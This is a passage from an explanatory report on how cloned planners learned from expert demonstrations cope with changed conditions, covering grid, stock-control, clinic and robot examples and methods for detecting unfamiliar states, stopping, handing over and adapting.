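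A 2020 competition included a track for unfamiliar patterns of generation and demand. Four of the five best entries combined a learned model with a simulator, and the fifth combined rules with a simulator. Simulating each action under current conditions lets a policy respond to demand that its training didn't cover. But the entries in the track with unplanned outages used the same mix of methods, so the result doesn't show that simulation is especially useful for changes in demand.

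Stock control is more exposed to changes in demand when the labels are calculated in hindsight from past demand, as at JD.com. If sales double permanently, every old label is too small. A model that takes recent sales as input can partly correct for this, but only if its training data include similar increases. JD.com's field experiment didn't isolate the effect of a lasting change in demand.

Responding to a changed objective is harder to learn from a log, because the objective usually stays constant throughout the log. If the clinic raises the penalty for refusing a routine patient from 50 to 100, the receptionist should refuse only when the chance of a later urgent call exceeds one half. Adding the penalty as an input wouldn't help a clone trained on the old log, where the penalty was always 50. A solver can produce demonstrations under many penalties, so a clone can learn how the decision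 depends on them. With a human expert, the clinic would have to record new decisions or infer an objective, which brings the difficulties of reward transfer.

Another option is to keep an optimiser inside the policy. If a model predicts only the number of urgent calls and a solver makes the booking, the clinic can change the penalty in the solver without retraining the model. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a 2025 neural network by Kim and colleagues that has a built-in optimisation step and can handle line limits it never trained on. That system didn't learn from solved examples, so it shows what the structure can do but not how well imitation transfers.

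### Does a larger model solve the problem?

Larger models trained on more data can still fail when conditions change. The most direct evidence comes from robots, where researchers fine-tune large models of images and language on demonstrations. Many of these models complete over 90% of the tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied conditions such as the camera position and the robot's starting pose, and success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Rewording the instructions made little difference, but only because the models largely ignored them.

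In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Models that had scored over 90% on the original tasks fell to 0%. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object. These models had evidently memorised much of what to do in each scene. The original test couldn't reveal this because its scenes were so similar to the demonstrations. Newer models may handle such changes better, but a high score on the original tasks wouldn't show that they do.

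Language models trained on solved plans have had similar trouble. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024) found that a model fine-tuned on a collection of planning problems did not plan robustly, because it did poorly on problems unlike those in training. Scale has since helped somewhat. GPT-5.4 looked further ahead than a small transformer in path-finding tests by Xu and colleagues, but teaching models to write out the search helped far more than making them bigger.

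The grid results also suggest that the choice of examples matters more than their number. The 42,000 examples with the right lines out of service were more useful than the 196,000 without those outages. A larger model or dataset is most likely to help if the training examples include variation in whatever is going to change.

### What structure can absorb and what needs new data

A policy can usually handle a change if it receives the change as an input and its training included the right response. More customers, more jobs or a moderately larger grid of the same kind can meet these conditions when the policy applies one learned function to every item. A new forecast can also meet them if the training log covers a wide enough range of forecasts. New capacity limits and penalties are easiest to handle when a solver makes the final decision, because someone can enter the new values directly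 into the solver.

A clone needs new data when a change alters the right response. De Jong and colleagues compared the actions that the greedy expert used with different lines out of service. The outages fell into two groups, and the expert used much the same actions within each group but few of the same actions in both. Demonstrations from one group are therefore unlikely to teach a clone to handle the other. Before collecting data, an analyst with a solver can make the same comparison by running the expert under each likely change and checking whether its decisions differ from those in the log.

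Recording more of an expert's decisions does not help a clone when the expert itself fails on the changed network. For most lines on the low-voltage side of the grid, the greedy expert failed on almost every day when that line alone was out. In those cases, the operator would need a better expert or other kinds of action, such as changing the output of power stations.

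## Can a copied planner recognise unfamiliar conditions and respond safely?

An ordinary clone keeps making decisions in states unlike anything in its training log. A safer planner would detect that a state is unfamiliar, take a sensible action immediately and learn the right response later. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others; an alarm, for example, is of little use if nobody is free to respond to it.

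### Disagreement as a warning

One way to detect unfamiliar states is to train several models on the same demonstrations and check where they disagree. Where there are plenty of demonstrations, training pushes all the models towards the expert's decision. Elsewhere, training doesn't force them to agree, so their decisions often differ.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a driving planner on this idea, called *robust imitative planning*. Each model $k$ estimates the probability $q_k(y\mid x)$ that the expert would drive path $y$ in scene $x$. The warning signal for a path is the variance of the models' scores,

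$$u(y)=\mathrm{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y\mid x)\right].$$

The car must still follow some path when the models disagree, so the planner needs a rule for choosing one. The cautious version takes the lowest score any model gives each path and picks the path whose lowest score is highest. The researchers illustrate this with three paths, two of which end in a crash. The last column is calculated from their scores.

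| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest score | Disagreement $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (crash) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| B (crash) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| C (safe) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.11 |

Used alone, model 1 would select path A and model 2 would select path B. The cautious rule selects C, because no model gives it a very low probability. A milder version averages the log scores and also selects C here. Both versions add a term that favours paths ending near the destination.

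CARNOVEL is a set of simulated driving tasks created to test the planner. The demonstrations came from an automatic driver in one simulated town, and the tests used roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns that the training data didn't contain. The table shows how often each planner reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| Planner | Odd turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
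|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Several models, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Several models, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Several models, lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The gain came from taking the models' disagreement into account, not just from having several models, since the version that used the most optimistic model did no better overall than a single model. The results are less clear for traffic violations and accidents per kilometre. On odd turns, the averaging planner had about 40% more of these than the single model, although the margins of error were wide. The best planner still failed on more than half of the roundabout runs.

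For each method, Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the warning signal four seconds before the crash. Disagreement between models was a useful warning, but a single model's probability for its chosen path was not.

### When the models are all wrong together

Several models can give the same answer and still be wrong, because they learn from the same log and usually have the same design. If every model has learned to repeat the last refusal, they will all keep turning patients away even when the clinic is half empty.

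Disagreement between the models also can't reveal a change that doesn't show up in the inputs. After a nearby practice closes, for example, the clinic's diaries look the same as before, so the models still agree and no alarm goes off. The clinic would do better to monitor demand directly. If sessions used to have about 25 urgent calls and the calls arrive independently, the standard deviation is at most about 5, so a session with 40 urgent calls is a strong sign that something has changed. Having the receptionist review a small random sample of decisions, including ones that raised no alarm, would help catch mistakes the models share.

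False alarms are a problem too. Suppose that 1% of states are dangerous, and that an alarm goes off in 90% of those and in 5% of the others. In 10,000 decisions there would be 585 alarms, only 90 of them correct. Filos and colleagues set their threshold to achieve a chosen rate of missed dangers, so the number of false alarms depends on how good the signal is.

### A rule for stopping

*Learning When to Stop* instead has the planner stop as soon as the log is no longer enough to determine what the expert would do. The method needs labelled demonstrations from the old setting and recordings of the same expert in the new one. The new recordings need to show only the states, not the decisions. Dashcam footage from another city, for example, shows where good drivers went but not how they moved the wheel.

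The method for a deterministic expert has four steps.

1. Find all the policies the learner can represent that match every decision in the old log.
2. Pick any one of them as the base policy.
3. Use the new recordings to pick a small group of the others as *validators*.
4. Run the base policy, and stop at the first state where any validator would decide differently.

Using every policy that matches the log as a validator would be safest, but the planner would then stop whenever any of them disagreed, which could be most of the time. The method therefore needs a few validators that detect the important disagreements.

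A game against an imagined opponent shows why a few validators are enough. The opponent picks any policy that matches the log, and wins on a recording if that policy departs from the base policy before any validator does. If the opponent draws the policy at random and the analyst draws nine validators in the same way, all ten are equally likely to depart first, so the opponent wins at most one time in ten. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that a single way of drawing validators works this well against every policy the opponent could pick. One of those policies is the expert's own, so the planner will usually stop before it does something the expert wouldn't. This is the advantage over ordinary disagreement, where nothing ensures that any of the models represents the expert's view.

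### What the guarantee covers

Let $m$ be the number of labelled sessions from the old setting, $n$ the number of recordings from the new one, and $R$ the most that a session can cost. The analyst chooses a tolerance $\eta$, and a smaller tolerance requires more validators. Leaving out a small term for approximate computation, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{stopping rate in the old setting}\;\le\;\frac{2Z}{m},$$

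$$\text{extra cost in the new setting}\;\le\;R\left(\eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}}+\frac{3Z}{n}\right),$$

where $Z=(K+1)\log|\Pi|+\log(5/\delta)$, $K$ is the number of validators and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can represent. As in the guarantee for plain cloning, the length of the plan matters only through $R$ and $|\Pi|$.

The guarantee requires a discouraging amount of data for a clinic. With a million possible policies, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.1, the method uses 140 validators and $Z$ is about 1,950. The clinic would need roughly 39,000 sessions from each setting to guarantee needless stops in at most 10% of sessions and an extra cost of at most 35% of the maximum. With 500 sessions, the theorem places no limit on the extra cost. Real performance may be much better than these worst-case limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

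The two guarantees also cover different settings. The limit on stopping applies only to the old setting. In the new setting, the planner could stop at the first call of every session and still satisfy the theorem, because the extra cost counts only decisions made before the stop. Guaranteeing a limit on stops there requires a further assumption about how different the two settings are.

The problem is harder when the expert sometimes chooses at random, because two policies may then differ slightly at every step without any single difference being alarming. The planner therefore adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. Halving the error can then require at least eight times as many labelled sessions, compared with four times for a deterministic expert. The guarantee also weakens under misspecification, when no available policy matches the expert exactly. If the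 best available policy departs from the expert in 4% of sessions, the corresponding term in the guarantee is proportional to the square root of 4%, which is 20%.

The only experiment used a simulated lunar lander. The demonstrations came from calm conditions, and the new setting had wind and a stronger initial push. With 30 labelled runs, 30 unlabelled runs, three validators and a suitable threshold, the planner almost never stopped in calm conditions and stopped much more often in the wind. This is encouraging, but the experiment replaced the game between opponent and validators with a simpler procedure that picks the candidate policies that disagree most with the base policy, so it supports the general idea more than the exact method in the theorem. An organisation would also have to choose a threshold before knowing how well different thresholds work.

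The data requirement seems an odd fit for much operational planning. If a clinic records each caller and the diary after every call, the change in the diary shows what the receptionist decided, so the analyst could train on the new sessions directly. The method makes more sense where recordings leave out the decision, as when patient records omit the doses given. Either way, somebody must already have worked in the new setting, so the method suits a planned move to a second site better than a sudden emergency.

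### Returning to familiar states

A planner that can't stop could instead try to return to states the expert visited. *Get Back Here* (Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, POIR, which combines a group of clones with a *world model*, a learned model of how each action changes the state. At every step, POIR does the following:

1. Generate 4,000 short action sequences by adding random noise to the clones' suggestions.
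2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence leads over the next five steps.
3. Score each predicted state $s$ by its distance to the nearest demonstrated state, $r(s)=-\min_{s_e}\lVert s-s_e\rVert$.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, then plan again.

POIR was tested on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with 200 human demonstrations for each, and the arm was started further and further from its usual position. When it had to put a can in a bin, POIR did about as well as the clones under normal conditions and had a 20–30% higher success rate with moderately unusual starts. The clones would reach for an object, miss it, and carry on as though they were holding it, whereas POIR often tried again.

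Cideron and colleagues don't give a formal guarantee, and their method depends on a world model that, before deployment, has been trained only on the expert's runs. The model is therefore likely to be least accurate in unfamiliar states, where the planner relies on it most. They also note that comparing distances works less well with large datasets or camera images, and that they didn't test the method on a physical robot.

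Returning to familiar states is the right response only if those states are still good. This was true in the robot tests, where the starting position or the amount of noise changed but the task didn't. It is also true for a warehouse that has accidentally ordered too much. But if demand has doubled, returning to last year's stock levels would cause shortages. At the clinic, the planner might be unable to return at all, because it can't cancel bookings that patients have already accepted.

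### Allowing for changed dynamics

Designers can also build a planner that tolerates limited change without having to recognise it. One way is to train it under many different conditions, but in the transfer test by Villin and colleagues, this helped only when those conditions were evenly spread.

In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) train the clone only once and add a second controller that corrects for changes as they happen. The clone learns to match both the expert's actions and how those actions vary with the state, which makes it more reliable after small deviations. The second controller predicts the system's next state, compares the prediction with what happened, and adds a correction to the clone's command to cancel the difference.

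Let $x^*_t$ be the state that the expert would have reached in the system as modelled, and $X_t$ the state that the combined planner reaches in the real one. The guarantee has the form

$$\max_t\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X_t-x^*_t\rVert\;\le\;\rho_{\text{copying}}+\rho_{\text{change}}.$$

The copying term shrinks at a rate of about $(\log n)/n$ as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. The term for changed dynamics doesn't depend on $n$, so more recordings of the old system can't reduce it.

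This guarantee assumes that the designers know a limit on the size of the unknown forces and noise, and that the model is accurate on the recorded runs. It also assumes that the expert's policy and the clone are both smooth, and that the modelled system is stable enough under the expert's control for runs from nearby starting points to converge at a known rate. In its current form, the combined result compares the real system with the recorded demonstrations, not with everything the expert might do. It also limits the distance between states, and an analyst would still have to translate that limit into cost.

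In a small simulation with 20 training runs, disturbances made the clone unstable when it acted alone. With the second controller, its distance from the expert stayed bounded. This kind of correction could suit generator outputs or order sizes, which can be adjusted by small amounts. It has no obvious equivalent for choosing a physician, because there are no intermediate options between one physician and another.

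### Handing over

Stopping is safe only if something else can take over in time. A car that gets four seconds' warning needs a driver already watching the road. A caller can probably wait half a minute for a solver, and a grid operator has five minutes between decisions. Handing over to a solver can therefore be practical, as long as the solver's model is up to date.

On the simulated power grid, De Jong and colleagues let the outage-aware expert handle only the overloads. The average decision then took about a fiftieth of the expert's usual time, which suggests that the expert made only about 2% of the decisions.

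People are harder to schedule, because one change can set off alarms everywhere at once. Suppose that ten clinics each take 100 calls in a five-hour session, and that a call passed to a person takes five minutes. If the planners pass on 2% of calls, handling them takes 100 minutes, a third of one person's session. If a flu outbreak raises the share to 40%, it takes 2,000 minutes and needs nearly seven people. A staffing plan based on the average rate would therefore provide too few people during an outbreak.

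The rule for returning control also affects the workload. *Learning When to Stop* analyses a version in which the expert takes over after the stop and finishes the session, so one disagreement on the fifth call would leave the receptionist with the remaining 95. Passing on only the doubtful calls would need fewer staff, but the guarantee doesn't cover a planner that resumes after stopping.

Whoever takes over also inherits the planner's earlier decisions. The analysis of handover therefore measures performance over the whole session, including any trouble the planner caused before it stopped. If the diary is already full when the alarm goes off, even an excellent receptionist can't find room for an urgent patient. Alarms are most useful before decisions that leave little slack, while the expert can still recover.

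### Adapting afterwards

An alarm can also show where new demonstrations would be most useful. Filos and colleagues built an adaptive version of their planner that hands control to the expert when disagreement between the models passes a threshold, then updates the models with the expert's decisions. On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, success rose with the number of new demonstrations. The method resembles DAgger but uses the expert only when the models disagree, so it can't correct mistakes that all the models share.

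The researchers warn that the method needs many examples and is prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new cases erases what a model learned from old ones. Keeping the old data protects against this but causes a problem when the right decision has changed. Suppose the same situation appears in 500 old sessions, in which the receptionist accepted the patient, and 50 new ones, in which the receptionist refused. A clone trained on all 550 learns to accept with a probability of 91%. The clinic could add an input that distinguishes the two periods, or drop the old examples if the change is permanent.

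POIR adapts without further help from the expert by adding its own runs to its world model's training data, so it learns how the changed system responds. After 500,000 steps of practice with the most unusual starting positions, its success rate was about 50 percentage points higher than the clones' on two of the three tasks. On the can task, POIR reached nearly 60%, while a GAIL-style method, which trains against a discriminator, reached 20% with the same amount of practice. However, practice improves only POIR's predictions, and its target is still the set of states that the expert used to visit.

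Learning from outcomes can also change the target, as with the reinforcement learning in JD.com's *ORPR*. A planner trained this way can find a response that nobody has demonstrated, but it needs a stated objective and has to try out bad decisions. That is acceptable in a good simulator, but in a real clinic some of those decisions would turn away urgent patients, so it is safer to start by asking the receptionist for new demonstrations.
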